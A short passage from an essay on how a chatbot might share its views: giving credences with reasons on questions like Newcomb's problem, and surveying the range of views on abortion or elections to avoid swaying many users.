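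This style takes longer to read, though, and the number can look more precise than it is, since a small change to the prompt may alter it. A single percentage also can't express doubt about whether the question has an answer, so the model would have to mention that separately. The answer still influences many users in the same direction, but less forcefully than a verdict does.

When a user asks what a model thinks about a question like Newcomb's problem, where few people would object to a chatbot having an opinion, the best answer seems to be a credence with reasons. If the credence changes whenever someone rewords the question, the model should leave out the number and say that it leans one way but not firmly. For abortion or an election, developers have a stronger reason to have the model survey the different views, because a model that shares its leaning could sway many people's votes.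 The model should then tell users that it is withholding its opinion, but it can still correct factual mistakes in either side's arguments.
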